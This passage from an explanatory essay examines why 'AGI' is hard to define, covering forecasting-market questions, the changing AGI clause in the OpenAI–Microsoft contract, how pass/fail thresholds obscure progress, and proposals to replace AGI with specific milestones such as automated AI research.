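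A newer model could probably pass those three tests by itself, and perhaps the game too. But someone has to run the tests and publish the results, and a company whose models solve Millennium Prize problems gains little by showing they can play *Montezuma's Revenge*. So the date is partly a forecast of whether anyone will do this. That may be why it moved only six weeks earlier in a year of rapid progress, while the date for the harder question moved by more than two and a half years.

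The harder question also depends on progress in robotics, because it requires a machine to assemble a model car. A language model could exceed every expert at desk work, and the question would still remain open until some machine could fit small parts together.

Forecasts can differ even when the rules are identical. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has shown an expected date of 2036. This is probably a mean, which a few very late guesses can make later, while Metaculus reports a median.

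Metaculus has had less trouble with questions about what companies say. It asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and the answer was no. Forecasters didn't have to agree on what AGI is. But even a claim can be hard to identify, as it was when reporters disagreed about what Brockman meant in September.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

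For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had financial terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The licence would not cover technology that counted as AGI. VentureBeat later reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

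This version didn't depend on a precise definition. OpenAI's board could interpret the charter's wording using its own judgment, much as Justice Stewart judged whether films were obscene. Unlike Stewart, the board would have an interest in the outcome, because it would be ruling on OpenAI's own obligations. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration of AGI.

In 2023 the companies agreed on a more concrete definition, which The Information revealed in December 2024. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

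Dollars have a true zero and equal steps, so the profit test avoided the problem of measuring intelligence. It also made some sense as a contract term, because investors would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them what it had promised. But it was a poor description of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, largely from advertising. Conversely, if several companies had machines that could do any job, competition might keep all their profits low.

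The test was also open to dispute because it depended on the *ability* to generate profits. Someone would have had to judge whether a system that had not yet earned $100 billion could do so. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. But it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they qualified as AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration than before.

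A panel needs criteria that it can defend to whichever company loses, but the companies announced neither the criteria nor the panel's members. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, again without giving the definition (OpenAI, 2026). Another part of the October agreement relied, as Moravec did, on computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, the models had to stay within limits on computing power.

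On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, which seems right, since the new terms depend on fixed dates rather than on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

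If Brockman's welcome to the AGI era had been a formal declaration, its effect would have depended on which version of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was in force. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could have put GPT-6 Astra outside Microsoft's licence. Under the 2023 terms, the two companies would have argued about OpenAI's future profits. Under the October 2025 terms, a panel would have had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a question on which the AI field can't agree, and OpenAI's payments would have depended on the decision. Under the terms in force by September 2026, a declaration would have had no effect.

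### What a threshold hides

Within ten days, three OpenAI executives gave different accounts of how close the company was to AGI. Shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Huxiu, Sam Altman told *Time* magazine that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI. Brockman then announced the AGI era.

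They may have agreed on what the model could do. But "80 percent of the way" means little unless the speaker names a measure. GPT-5.5, for example, looked close to the goal on GDPval but far from it on the Remote Labor Index.

Reporting only whether a model has passed a threshold avoids having to measure how far away it is, but omits most of the information. If AGI meant doing at least as well as people on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best model of October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 would both have failed. Anyone who saw only those two results would have missed a sixfold improvement from the first model to the second, which freelancers in those fields had good reason to care about.

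A pass mark also hides differences among the models above it. If the rule were to match professionals on half the tasks in GDPval, the best model of September 2025 would have narrowly failed and GPT-5.5 would have passed easily, but so would a model that scored 51 percent. The verdict changes between 49 and 51 percent, where the scores barely differ, and stays the same from 51 to 100. Planners who rely on a single date for AGI can similarly overlook changes that come before it. The conference-goers of 2018 expected machines to be able to do 60 percent of paid tasks within ten years, so most of the effect on workers could come long before the 90 percent mark.

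### Dropping AGI as a target

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should stop aiming at AGI. They list six "traps" that the term makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals and so never discuss which goal they should pursue.

Vague goals also make for bad science. An experiment meant to show progress towards AGI can hardly fail if nobody has said what result would count against it. Definitions can also hide value judgements, for example by treating economic value as the natural measure of ability. Researchers may adopt goals because of money, fashion or luck, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that even Chollet's ARC tests may do more harm than good in this way, because of the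 publicity around each new record.

The paper's most practical argument is about generality. Developers who call a tool general can put off deciding what it is for, so nobody knows how to test it. An engineer can check whether a kettle boils water under normal conditions, but there are no normal conditions for a machine meant to do anything. The last trap is exclusion, in which a few companies set the goal for everybody. One of the paper's examples is the $100 billion profit test.

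Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that these problems exist throughout AI research and say only that talk of AGI makes them worse. Abandoning the term would therefore solve less than their title suggests. One of their examples of harm from exclusion is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, and its makers weren't trying to build AGI.

They also consider the reply that AGI needs a better definition, and praise the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues as a serious attempt. But they argue that people will keep projecting hopes and fears onto the term however carefully researchers define it, because it carries so much cultural weight. Events have tended to support this view. Those levels and the Hendrycks score were both available by September 2026, but neither Brockman nor Huang used them.

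They propose that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is kinder than AGI, but it would be even harder to tell when anyone had reached it.

### Specific milestones

Toner and Todd would both replace AGI with milestones chosen for their consequences. Todd's list includes AI that can automate coding, AI research, most remote work, or production of its own chips and solar panels. Automating AI research matters because it could speed up all later progress. A system might do this while still unable to do most other jobs, so people waiting for AGI might not notice. Todd estimated about a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029.

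A milestone still needs a definition, and Todd borrows several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its definition of an "automated coder" is fairly clear: a system that could replace the whole software engineering staff of a leading AI project. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" must be twice as far ahead of the project's best human researcher as that person is ahead of the median one. Comparing gaps this way requires at least an interval scale of research ability, which nobody has established.

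For automated AI research, Todd suggests a more usable test, which is whether a company's progress would slow more if it stopped using its AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers. No company is likely to try both, but people who know how it does its work could at least estimate the answer.

The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also prefer a milestone. They aim to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and say they will "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This gives up the main advantage of a milestone, because OpenAI can fit the definition to whatever it has built by then.

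Todd also makes the best case for keeping a broad goal. An AI that can do only some of what people do is a tool that makes the people who do the rest more productive. An AI that can do nearly everything is more like an enormous new supply of workers, and could lead to explosive economic growth or leave people without power. No single item on a list of milestones marks that change, because when machines take over one occupation, such as programming or bookkeeping, its workers can look for other work. A government planning for mass unemployment needs to know whether displaced workers will have any work left to move to, and that depends on the whole range of jobs.

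Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a field sometimes needs broad agreement on one goal, as countries do in responding to climate change. But fewer people share the goal of AGI than its supporters suppose. Todd reports that only about 70 percent of people at the largest AI conference, and about 10 percent of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for. A government could keep the broad goal and drop the label by asking when machines will be able to do nearly every existing job as cheaply as people. It would have to word the question carefully, because researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two versions of it.
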